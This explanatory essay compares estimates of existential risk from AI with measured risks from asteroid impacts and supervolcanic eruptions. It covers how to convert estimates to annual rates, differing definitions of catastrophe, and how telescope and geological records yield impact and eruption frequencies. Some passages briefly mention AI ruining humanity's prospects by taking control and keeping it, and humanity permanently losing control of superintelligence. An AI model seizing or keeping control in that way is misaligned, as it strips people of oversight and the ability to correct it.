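# Using asteroids and other well-measured hazards to judge the risk from AI

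## What is being compared, and in what units

Artificial intelligence (AI) has never caused a global disaster, so nobody can estimate the chance of one from past cases. People who want a number often start from a hazard that does have a record, usually asteroid impacts or supervolcanic eruptions, which leave traces that scientists can count and date. A benchmark hazard is a hazard used this way to judge another risk.

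The best-known comparison of this kind is a table in *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. It gives Ord's personal estimates of the chance that various things cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. By that term Ord means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers extinction but also a collapse or a dystopia from which humanity never recovers. The main entries, as McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, and the forum writer MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, relay them, are these:

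| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics (which Ord does not class as natural) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology or dystopian regimes | 1 in 50 |
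| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human ones) | 1 in 10 |

On these figures, AI is 100,000 times as likely as an asteroid or comet to ruin humanity's future, and 1,000 times as likely as all natural hazards combined.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act according to human goals and values, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that improve themselves.

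Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs the company AMI Labs, uses nuclear war as a benchmark to argue the reverse. He thinks any guess is a wild one, but that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Ord ranks the two risks in the opposite order and estimates that the risk from AI is a hundred times that from nuclear war.

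Ord, Hubinger and LeCun clearly disagree about the risk from AI. It is harder to say by how much, because Ord's number is for any permanent ruin of humanity within a century, Hubinger's is for the death of everyone within a decade, and LeCun's remark has no time period.

### Counted, modelled and subjective probabilities

The numbers also come from different sources, and some are calculated from counts of past events. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) contrasts the figures for AI with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on more than a century of aviation records. A count can mislead if the record is short or conditions have since changed, but anyone can check it.

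Other probabilities come from a model. Shendruk's example is tomorrow's chance of rain, which forecasters get from physics and a long record of past weather. A model can also give a probability for something that has never happened. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts that before the first atomic bomb test, Enrico Fermi offered fellow physicists a mischievous wager on whether the blast would set the atmosphere alight. Hans Bethe had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. An estimate like Bethe's is only as good as the physics behind it, which in his case was good.

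Hubinger's 10% and Ord's 1 in 10 are subjective probabilities, meaning that they state a person's degree of belief and need not rest on counted cases. The asteroid entry in Ord's table rests partly on counts and partly on judgement. Astronomers and geologists can count how often large objects hit the Earth, but no human has seen an impact of the size that might end humanity. Estimating the chance that nobody would recover from one therefore needs a model, and settling on one round figure takes judgement. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, borrows a formula from risk analysis that multiplies the probability of a hazard, the value of what lies in its path, and the vulnerability of that thing to the hazard. For an asteroid, the probability of the hazard comes from counts and the vulnerability from a model. For AI, Benthall complains,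 the word "AI" is too imprecise even to name the hazard, and every term has to come from somebody's judgement.

Critics think this disqualifies the AI numbers. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at an AI company take it for an expert estimate, yet nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, more or less concedes the point. He told CNN, in an interview that Scribner quotes, that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

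The argument for stating the hunch as a number is that a word like "unlikely" could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, which call for very different responses. MichaelA defends Ord's table on roughly these grounds, since it lets readers find the exact entry where they disagree with Ord. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Gold's complaint, which is about what listeners infer from the percent sign. A listener who sees "1 in 1,000,000" for asteroids in the same column as "1 in 10" for AI has little reason to suspect that the two estimates were reached in different ways.

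### What a benchmark hazard is for

Some comparisons are only meant to give a feel for the size of a number. The *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, ranks well-known people's estimates of AI doom alongside the risks of a single trigger pull in Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumps and a shark attack in a given year. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) described Hubinger's figure as slightly below the odds of the Jets, an American football team, making the 2026 playoffs. Such comparisons work if the reader knows the benchmark well, even if it does not resemble AI. So an asteroid is a decent aid for picturing 1 in a million, but a poor one for picturing 10%.

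Ranking risks is more demanding, because the entries must describe the same sort of event over the same period. But a ranking can be right even when the estimates are far off. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be 3 times too high or too low. If the AI estimate is 3 times too high and the asteroid estimate 3 times too low, the ratio between them falls from 100,000 to about 11,000. MichaelA found a factor of 3 surprisingly confident for this subject and joked that 10 to 50 might be closer. Dividing Ord's AI estimate by 50 gives 1 in 500, still 2,000 times the asteroid estimate. If only the AI estimate were wrong, it would have to be more than 100,000 times too high to reverse the order. LeCun presumably thinks the error is about that large, and arithmetic on Ord's estimates can't show that he is wrong.

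A benchmark can also set a tolerable level of risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, even if inside an AI laboratory the same 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Using a benchmark this way requires a value judgement that ranking risks does not. It assumes that people accept the benchmark risk and that what they accept in one setting should govern another. Asteroids fit this use awkwardly because nobody chose that risk or profits from it, and for nearly all of history nobody could do anything about it. Living with it is therefore weak evidence that people consent to any other risk.

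All of these are deliberate choices of benchmark, which differ from anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number a person has just seen, relevant or not. Someone who picks the asteroid rate as a benchmark can explain why it bears on the question, and would revise the comparison if astronomers revised the rate. Anchoring needs no such link, so the Jets' playoff odds could pull a reader's estimate of AI risk just as the asteroid rate could. The same number can serve as a benchmark and also act as an anchor. A questionnaire that mentions 1 in a million to explain small probabilities may also lower the answers, an effect that experimenters have tested directly. MichaelA worried that people would anchor too strongly on Ord's figures, and later noted that if other careful estimates landed close to Ord's, either Ord might be about right or the other estimates might have been anchored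 on his.

### Putting both risks over the same period

A chance per decade and a chance per century need a common unit, and the usual one is the average chance per year. Let *p* be the chance over *n* years and *r* the chance in any single year, on the assumption that it stays the same throughout. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − *r*, and through all *n* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. That has to equal 1 − *p*, which gives

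annual rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

Experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Over 78 years, that comes to 1 − 0.97^(1/78), or about 0.039% a year. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. An asteroid rate of 1 in 100 million a year adds up to almost exactly 1 in a million per century, which is Ord's figure.

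| Estimate | Chance | Period | Average per year | Multiple of the asteroid rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet (Ord) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 years | 0.000001% | 1 |
| AI, extinction (XPT experts) | 3% | 78 years | 0.039% | 39,000 |
| AI, existential catastrophe (Ord) | 10% | 100 years | 0.105% | 105,000 |
| AI, death of all humans (Hubinger) | more than 10% | 10 years | more than 1.05% | more than 1,000,000 |

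For small probabilities, dividing by the number of years gives nearly the same annual risk as the formula. A 10% chance over ten years is 1% a year by division and 1.05% by the formula. For large probabilities, division gives too low a figure. A 95% chance over a century is 0.95% a year by division but about 3% by the formula.

Using the wrong period causes a larger error than skipping the formula. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later restates it as a chance that AI destroys humanity "by 2030". That shortens the period from ten years to about four and raises the implied rate from 1.05% to about 2.6% a year. Many published estimates have no stated period, as PauseAI warns about its own list, so they can't be converted to an annual rate.

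The formula also assumes a constant yearly risk, which suits asteroids much better than AI. McAleese, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separates state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in an exposed condition and accumulates over the years; asteroid strikes are the standard example. A step risk is concentrated around one event, such as the creation of the first AI far more capable than any human. Once the step is over, either the disaster has happened or most of the danger has passed. If Hubinger's 10% for a decade reflected a steady yearly risk, the risk over a century would be 65% (1 − 0.9^10), but Hubinger did not claim this. Someone who expects the whole danger to fall within the next ten years could consistently give 10% for both the decade and the century.

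The yearly figure for AI is an average, not a forecast for any particular year. It is often safer to leave the AI estimate over its own period and convert the asteroid risk to match, because the asteroid rate is close to constant. Over one decade the asteroid risk is about 1 in 10 million, and a 10% risk from AI is a million times that. Someone who thinks all the AI danger falls in the first decade would still put the risk over a century at 10%, but the asteroid risk would rise to about 1 in 1 million, making the ratio 100,000. The ratio differs tenfold even though the beliefs are the same, which is a reason to distrust any comparison that omits the period when it says how many times likelier AI is than an asteroid.

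### Which event the number is for

The rows of the table above also describe different outcomes. Hubinger spoke of killing all humans. In the XPT, extinction meant that the population fell below 5,000, and catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. Ord's existential catastrophe also covers more than extinction, because it includes futures in which billions of people are alive but have permanently lost their prospects.

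Moving from extinction to catastrophe raises the AI estimate. The XPT's experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, against 3% for extinction, and 12% over 78 years is about 0.164% a year. Dividing that by the asteroid rate of 1 in 100 million makes AI appear 164,000 times as likely, up from 39,000. But that asteroid rate still covers only impacts that would cause human extinction. Smaller impacts are far more common, and some that would spare the species could kill a tenth of it. If, for illustration, impacts that deadly came 100 times as often, or once in a million years, the ratio would drop to about 1,600. Moving to catastrophe raises the AI rate by a factor of 4.2, so the ratio falls whenever the asteroid rate rises by more than that.

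Comparing the risks of existential catastrophe instead of extinction may well raise the ratio. An asteroid that leaves survivors ruins humanity's prospects only if they never rebuild, while AI could ruin them without killing anyone, by taking control and keeping it. If we add an invented 7% for permanent loss of control without extinction to the 3% for extinction, and double the asteroid rate to 1 in 50 million a year, the ratio rises from 39,000 to about 67,000. Different invented numbers would give a different ratio, but the broader definition leaves more room for the AI risk to increase.

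Ord's 1 in 10 is for "unaligned AI", and MichaelA could not tell whether that term covers only systems that pursue their own goals, or also systems that try to obey but make mistakes, systems that obey a malicious owner, and systems that destabilise something else, such as nuclear deterrence. If it covers only the first kind, Ord puts the total risk from AI above 1 in 10. The figure already allows for the considerable effort that Ord expects people to put into making AI safe, as McAleese notes, and would be higher without it.

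Public statements are even less precise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment, and adds that in that case "most people could die". Permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe, but the death of most people is short of extinction. Benthall responds to another researcher's phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" by asking what outcomes are similarly bad.

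LeCun's benchmark is loose in the same way. If a "nuclear Holocaust" is a war that ends humanity's prospects, Ord's estimate for it is 1 in 1,000, and the risk from AI must be well below that. If it is a war that kills hundreds of millions, someone might give it a 10% chance this century. They could then agree with LeCun that AI doom is a lot less likely and still put it at 1%, which is 10,000 times Ord's figure for an asteroid.

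## How often large asteroids and supervolcanoes strike

Ord's figure for asteroids and comets, 1 in a million per century, starts from how often objects of a given size hit the Earth, which astronomers can measure. Large impacts are rarer than small ones. The magnitude-frequency relation is a curve showing how often events of at least a given size occur, and volcanologists draw one for eruptions too. Anyone who uses either hazard as a benchmark picks a point on its curve, so an error in the curve carries over into the comparison with AI.

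### From telescope surveys to an impact rate

Astronomers find the impact rate for objects of a given size by multiplying the number that travel near the Earth by each one's chance of hitting it in a year.

Estimating how often large asteroids strike starts with a catalogue of known asteroids. Astronomers photograph the sky with survey telescopes and pick out points of light that move against the stars. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) listed 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids at the beginning of that month. Astronomers had discovered nearly 2,700 near-Earth objects since January. Many more remain unseen, so the next step is to estimate the catalogue's completeness, the share of the real population it contains.

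Harris (2014), in *Near-Earth-object survey progress and population of small near-Earth asteroids*, describes a method for estimating the number of asteroids that also works for wildlife. If 80 of every 100 asteroids a survey detects are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 80% complete, and dividing the number of known asteroids by 0.8 gives an estimate of the total. But some asteroids are easier to see than others, and if surveys keep detecting the same easy ones, the catalogue looks more complete than it is.

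Asteroid size is also hard to measure, because a telescope records brightness, and a small shiny asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. In *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which dark asteroids make up a quarter of the population at any given size but only 2.5% of those at any given brightness. To correct for this, they combine a visible-light survey with over 15,000 detections and an infrared survey that detected only 428 objects but measured their heat, which reveals how dark they are. For the visible-light survey, they also simulate large numbers of asteroids on different orbits and check which ones the telescope would have detected. If it would have detected one in ten of some kind, each real detection of that kind represents ten asteroids.

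An estimated 830 ± 60 near-Earth objects are wider than 1 km, and 20,000 ± 2,000 are wider than 140 m. About 6.5 million are wider than 10 m.

The second number, the chance that a particular object hits the Earth, comes from simulating orbits. It is roughly 2 in a billion a year and somewhat higher for small objects than for large ones. For an object about 1 km wide, it is around 1.9 in a billion, and multiplying that by 830 gives 1.6 impacts per million years, or one about every 640,000 years. For objects above 140 m, multiplying 2.3 in a billion by 20,000 gives 46 impacts per million years, or one about every 20,000 years.

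| Diameter of at least | Average interval between impacts | Long-run chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 40 years (10 years from observed fireballs) | more than 90% |
| 140 m | 20,000 years | 1 in 200 |
| 1 km | 640,000 years | 1 in 6,400 |
| 5 km | 33 million years | 1 in 330,000 |

A 5 km asteroid impact is about 50 times rarer than a 1 km one, so any estimate of asteroid risk must specify a size. The relevant size for a comparison with human extinction depends on how an impact would affect people.

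In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) estimated the impact rate for objects larger than 140 m more directly. They generated five million imaginary objects from an earlier version of the NEOMOD model and followed their orbits for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which is a rate of 4 in a billion per object per year. With an estimated 22,800 real objects, that gives 9.1 impacts per 100,000 years, or about one every 11,000 years.

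This is about twice the NEOMOD 3 rate, but it is based on only three hits. Nugent and colleagues note that one hit fewer or more would have changed the result to 6 or 12 per 100,000 years. A standard 95% interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, or 2 to 27 hits per 100,000 years. So the two results don't conflict, and the NEOMOD 3 rate is based on far more data.

Nugent and colleagues also list earlier estimates, going back to 1941, which range from 1 to 50 impacts per 100,000 years. One from 1958 is 4.6, almost exactly the modern value. *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated* (Harris and Chodas, 2021) and the earlier NEOMOD model both give 4.

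Nugent and colleagues compare the impact rate with everyday dangers and find that an impact by an asteroid larger than 140 m is more likely than a given person being struck by lightning. This is correct, but it compares an impact anywhere on Earth during an average lifetime of 71 years with a lightning strike on one particular person. An asteroid near the 140 m threshold could fall in an ocean and kill nobody. Nugent and colleagues say openly that they chose to compare the events this way, but a reader who remembers only the headline could easily conclude that asteroids kill more people than lightning.

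### Checking the rate against craters and fireballs

Craters on the Moon provide an independent test of estimated impact rates, since the same population of asteroids hits the Earth and the Moon, and the Moon has no weather to erase the craters. Nesvorný and colleagues assume that the Earth receives 20 times as many impacts as the Moon and that a 1 km asteroid makes a lunar crater about 20 km wide. Their predicted number of craters falls roughly between two standard counts, which disagree with each other. The test is less reliable for large craters because young lunar surfaces have too few of them. Geologists have to count them on old surfaces, which a different population of objects may have hit.

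Fireballs provide a check on the asteroid model's estimates for small objects. Observers can estimate an object's energy from the flash it makes in the atmosphere, and their records suggest that a 10 m object arrives about every 10 years on average, while the model gives 40 years. Nesvorný and colleagues call the mismatch a problem and suggest that they may have the brightness of small asteroids wrong, because the infrared survey detected hardly any below 100 m and they had to extrapolate. Granvik and colleagues (2018), in *Debiased orbit and absolute-magnitude distributions for near-Earth objects*, had already reported a possible discrepancy for objects the size of those that exploded over Tunguska in 1908 and Chelyabinsk in 2013.

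The fourfold disagreement about 10 m asteroids matters little here, because objects that size can't threaten humanity and so aren't the benchmark. The estimates agree much better for 1 km objects. Nesvorný and colleagues put the interval between impacts at 570,000 to 660,000 years, and a 2020 study they cite put it at 750,000 years.

### How a catalogue lowers this century's risk

The rates so far are long-run averages, and they would apply to this century if nobody had ever looked up. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit well enough, they can calculate where it will be for the next hundred years. If it will miss, it adds nothing to this century's risk, although it still counts towards the average over millions of years. The risk that remains comes from the objects nobody has found:

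remaining risk = long-run risk × (1 − completeness)

Estimates of the share of asteroids larger than 140 m found so far range from 38% (Grav 2023) to 55%, and Nugent and colleagues use an average of 46%. At that average, counting only the undiscovered asteroids lowers the long-run chance of an impact from 1 in 200 per century to about 1 in 370.

For objects above 1 km the effect is much larger. Harris and Chodas found that rounding brightness to one decimal place in the official catalogue had shifted the boundaries of its size classes. Behind the Black's *Astronomers reduce estimate of still undiscovered dangerous asteroids* reports that correcting this cut the estimated number of dangerous asteroids still to find from 100 to fewer than 40. If 40 of the 830 objects above 1 km are still missing, the catalogue is 95% complete, and the chance of such an impact this century is about 1 in 130,000,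 compared with a long-run chance of 1 in 6,400.

The remaining risk is less certain than the long-run rate because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers, the estimated total and the number found. If astronomers have found 790 objects, raising the estimated total by 7% to 890, the top of Nesvorný and colleagues' range, would leave 100 missing and make the remaining risk 2.5 times as high.

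The formula also assumes that the missing asteroids have much the same orbits as the known ones. Nugent and colleagues think this is right, except for objects from outside the solar system, because estimates of the impact rate have stayed broadly similar while the number of known objects has grown enormously. The formula is also weak on comets from the far edge of the solar system, since a catalogue of near-Earth asteroids can't be used to predict their arrival.

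A comparison of asteroids with AI over this century should use the remaining risk, because the long-run average measures how dangerous asteroids are to a civilisation without telescopes.

### 2024 YR4, from 3% to zero

Unlike a long-run impact rate, the probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth can change within weeks. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 with a telescope in Chile in late December 2024, and early calculations showed that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* gives its width as 40 to 90 m, large enough to devastate a local area. In late January 2025 the chance of impact passed 1%. That made it the first asteroid since Apophis, a much larger one, to rise above level 2 on the ten-point Torino scale of impact danger, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026).

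Around the full moon in February 2025, the sky was too bright for ground-based telescopes to see the faint asteroid 2024 YR4, as NASA's *Dark Skies Bring New Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4, Lower Impact Probability* explains. After observations resumed, the estimated chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 rose to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Smithsonian magazine's *Chance of Asteroid Strike in 2032 Drops Sharply After Record-Setting Rise* reports that the estimate fell to 1.5% a day later. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives a chance of 0.004% later that month.

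When an asteroid is going to pass close to the Earth and miss, we should expect the estimated chance of a hit to rise and then collapse. For example, an asteroid might be equally likely to cross at any point along a line a million kilometres long. If the Earth, which is about 12,700 km wide, sits on that line, the chance of a hit is 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%, although the asteroid has not changed course. Eventually the line usually becomes too short to include the Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

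The same thing then happened with the Moon. The chance of a lunar impact was 1.7% in February 2025 and had risen to 4.3% by that summer. The asteroid had become too faint for any telescope except the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed it twice in February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives enough numbers to reproduce the 4.3%. Before the new observations, the asteroid's predicted crossing point on one axis of a plane through the Earth was −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. To hit the Moon, it had to cross between −260,500 and −257,870 km. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of that was about 4.2%. The Webb observations moved the prediction to −280,610 km and cut the standard deviation to 720 km, which left the nearest edge of the range 28 standard deviations away.

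NASA (2026) stressed that the orbit of the asteroid 2024 YR4 had not changed and that astronomers just knew it more precisely. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 km above the Moon's surface. The latest study, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026), estimates that it is about 61 m wide and rules out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

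If astronomers' probabilities are well calibrated, about 31 of every 32 asteroids that reach 3.1% will miss. One miss is consistent with that rate and proves very little, so it doesn't show that the 3.1% was a false alarm or a bad estimate. At the beginning of December 2026, ESA's risk list had 2,221 objects with a non-zero chance of impact. The chance for one of them, 2026 WM3, began to fall within days of its joining the list.

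The asteroid's 3.1% happens to be close to the 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 that the XPT's experts gave. But the asteroid figure was the chance of a regional disaster on a known date, and astronomers revised it after only a few more nights of observation.

### Reading eruptions from the geological record

Volcanologists have no equivalent of the asteroid catalogue. They can't list the eruptions to come and check them off one by one, so they have to work from past eruptions, and for the largest ones that means deposits of rock and ash. They measure an eruption's magnitude by the mass it throws out:

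magnitude = log₁₀(mass in kilograms) − 7

A super-eruption has a magnitude of at least 8, which means it ejects at least a thousand billion tonnes of material. Each whole step up the magnitude scale means ten times the mass. The largest recorded eruption of the past 100,000 years, at Toba in Indonesia about 73,000 years ago, had a magnitude of 9.1.

A widely used estimate from 2004 drew on 42 eruptions of magnitude 8 or more over 36 million years. That averages one every 860,000 years, but erosion and later deposits hide old eruptions, so the true rate must be higher. The published estimate was one eruption every 45,000 to 714,000 years.

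*The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) used a shorter but fuller record, a database of 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years, which still has large gaps. If eruptions happen at a steady rate and geologists have found them all, a running total plotted against time should form a straight line. The line bends sharply for smaller eruptions, because far fewer are recorded from the distant past than from recent centuries. Rougier and colleagues judged by eye when the record for each size class became complete and discarded everything older. This left mostly eruptions from the past 2,000 years, except at the largest sizes. The record is incomplete even for the past thousand years. *Regional and global under-recording of large explosive eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and Cashman, 2018) found that the chance of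 an eruption being recorded broadly follows the spread of European colonies.

Rounding also distorted the eruption database, in which far too many magnitudes were whole numbers. For 163 eruptions, the compilers had converted a coarser index into whole-number magnitudes, so a 6 on the index, which can mean anything from 6.0 to 6.9, became exactly 6.0. Other geologists had probably rounded to the nearest whole number. Rougier and colleagues therefore grouped eruptions into classes centred on whole numbers, so that most rounded values would stay in the right class.

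Dividing the number of eruptions in each class by the number of years gives a rate. Between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, the database held only four eruptions in 100,000 years, about a third of what the trend through the other classes suggested. Rougier and colleagues could think of no physical reason for a dip at that size, and concluded that perhaps eight eruptions were missing or in the wrong class. Geologists do sometimes underestimate the volume of large eruptions. When they included material that had stayed inside the crater at Santorini in Greece, the eruption's estimated magnitude rose from 7.1 to 7.3.

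A smooth curve fitted across all eruption sizes, allowing for missing and misplaced eruptions, gave an average interval of 17,000 years between eruptions of magnitude 8 and above, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years.

That estimate depends heavily on much smaller eruptions. Rougier and colleagues acknowledge that relying on them would be inappropriate if super-eruptions have a fundamentally different mechanism. But reading the rates by eye before fitting the curve gave about 20,000 years, so the choice of curve made little difference. For magnitude 7, the method gave an interval of 1,200 years, about three times as long as in three of the four earlier studies they compare, so it does not simply make every eruption look more frequent.

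### Later checks on the 17,000 years

Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, tested the rates with a different kind of evidence. Large eruptions send sulphur high into the atmosphere, and some of it settles on Antarctica, where it leaves spikes of sulphate in the ice. In the part of one ice core that covers the past 200,000 years, they counted 678 spikes big enough to suggest a magnitude of 6.5 or more. That is 3.4 per thousand years, compared with 2.75 from the geological record. At magnitude 7 the two methods agree almost exactly, with 0.78 and 0.8 per thousand years. (The paper's abstract reports only 75 spikes at that level, which would be 0.38 per thousand years. But the main text counts 76 above a higher threshold, so the abstract's figure looks like a slip.)

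The sulphate spikes in the ice also accumulate at a nearly constant rate, which supports the 17,000-year estimate's assumption that eruptions are steady. The spikes can't be used to estimate a separate rate for magnitude 8 eruptions, because the amount of sulphate depends on the magma's sulphur content and the volcano's location as well as the eruption's size. For example, Toba threw out more material than any other eruption in the geological database, but the largest spike that could be Toba ranks only 16th in those 200,000 years.

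Counting known super-eruptions gives a rougher check. Silicon Republic's *When did the Guatemalan super-eruption occur?* (2025) reports that researchers at the University of St Andrews dated one at Lake Atitlán to 79,500 years ago, and that there have been only a handful in the past 100,000 years. Over that time, an average interval of 17,000 years would produce about six, 45,000 years would produce two, and 714,000 years would most likely produce none. A handful fits the revised figure of 17,000 years best, if the researchers use "super-eruption" to mean magnitude 8.

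### Chances per century

Rougier and colleagues treat eruptions as random events with a constant rate. With an average interval of 17,000 years, the chance of an eruption in the next century is about 100 divided by 17,000, or 1 in 170, however long ago the last one happened.

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid above 1 km, long-run average | 640,000 years | 1 in 6,400 |
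| Asteroid above 1 km, if 40 of 830 are still undiscovered | not applicable | 1 in 130,000 |
| Magnitude 8 eruption, 2004 estimate | 45,000 to 714,000 years | 1 in 450 to 1 in 7,100 |
| Magnitude 8 eruption, 2018 estimate | 17,000 years (5,200 to 48,000) | 1 in 170 (1 in 52 to 1 in 480) |

Asteroids are a much better benchmark than supervolcanoes. Astronomers have found most of the asteroids above 1 km and can calculate their paths. The eruption rate is based on a few very large events and a trend from smaller ones, and its 95% range spans a factor of nine. In fourteen years the estimate rose to 2.6 times the top of its earlier range, or 42 times the bottom. Finding more old eruptions will make the average rate more precise, but it can't rule out any of this century's risk, as finding an asteroid and calculating its path can.

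A revision like that changes a comparison with AI even if the estimate for AI stays the same. Ord's 10% estimate for AI this century was 45 to 714 times the chance of a magnitude 8 eruption on the 2004 figures, and is 17 times on the 2018 figure. These ratios count every such eruption, including any that humanity would survive. For asteroids above 1 km, the same 10% is 640 times the long-run chance of an impact, but 13,000 times the chance that remains if only 40 are undiscovered. Most of the uncertainty in the volcanic ratio comes from the geology. With asteroids, a larger danger is that someone quotes the ratio without saying which of the two rates they used.

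## From the frequency of impacts and eruptions to the chance of extinction

Magnitude 8 eruptions happen about every 17,000 years, but that rate alone does not give the chance that one of them ends the human species. Finding that chance takes a second probability:

P(extinction) = P(event) × P(extinction given the event)

Astronomers and geologists can measure how often impacts and eruptions happen, but the chance that one would cause extinction has to come from models and judgement. Both figures have to describe events of the same size. Multiplying the frequency of 1 km impacts by the deadliness of 10 km ones would give far too high a risk.

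### Darkness, famine and survivors

Large impacts and eruptions threaten humanity mainly through the food supply. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute describes how in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022). An eruption sends sulphur gas into the stratosphere, where it turns into droplets that stay up for months or years and reduce temperature and rainfall. A large impact also cools and dries the surface, and it can start fires around the world and damage the ozone layer. After either event, vegetation declines and people may starve.

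A modeller therefore has to estimate how cold and dark it gets, how many harvests fail, how many people survive and whether they recover. Even the physics is uncertain. Baum cites climate modelling in which the Toba eruption cooled the Earth by 8 to 17°C, and a later study in which the parts of Africa where humans lived cooled by less than 4°C. The later steps depend on food stocks, trade and politics, which are harder to model than the climate.

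Asteroid risk assessments have often replaced most of these steps with an assumption. In slides for NASA, Mathias (2019) described the standard model of an impact's global effects as "completely based on assumptions and not tied to specific physics", although global effects are the largest hazard in the assessments that use it. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) quoted a model in which asteroids kill an average of 91 people a year, about half of them in impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. That model set the threshold for such a catastrophe well below a diameter of 3 km, the best estimate at the time. Nugent and colleagues note that all of these models are hard to validate because there is so little data on global effects.

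Extinction also requires far more than mass death. An event that killed 99.99% of the roughly 8 billion people alive would leave about 800,000. Under the XPT's definition, extinction means a population below 5,000, so fewer than one person in 1.6 million would survive.

Views differ widely on how large an asteroid would have to be to cause human extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, consider the possibility that only impacts above 5 km threaten extinction. Popular Science's *How Big Would A Meteorite Have To Be To Wipe Out All Human Life?* gives a figure of about 60 miles (97 km). No known near-Earth asteroid comes close to that size, so if that figure is right, the risk this century is practically zero.

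### One eruption rate, many answers

The table below combines the 2018 range for magnitude 8 eruptions with three invented values for the chance that such an eruption causes extinction. Each cell gives the chance of extinction per century.

| Chance of extinction given an eruption | One eruption every 5,200 years | Every 17,000 years | Every 48,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 520 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 4,800 |
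| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5.2 million | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 48 million |

Uncertainty in the geology changes the estimated volcanic risk by a factor of nine, while the choice of row changes it by a factor of 10,000. In the middle column, Ord's 10% estimate for AI is from 170 times to 1.7 million times the volcanic risk.

Humanity's survival of past eruptions slightly narrows the estimate of how likely one is to cause extinction. Baum lists four eruptions in the past 100,000 years at or above the magnitude 8 threshold, including Toba. If each had had a 50% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all four would have been about 6%. At 10% each, it would have been 66%, so we can't use these four survivals to tell whether the chance per eruption is 10% or 1 in 100,000.

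Toba gives some reason to prefer the lower rows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, which researchers once suspected had nearly wiped out humans. Most great ape species also show no population collapse from that time.

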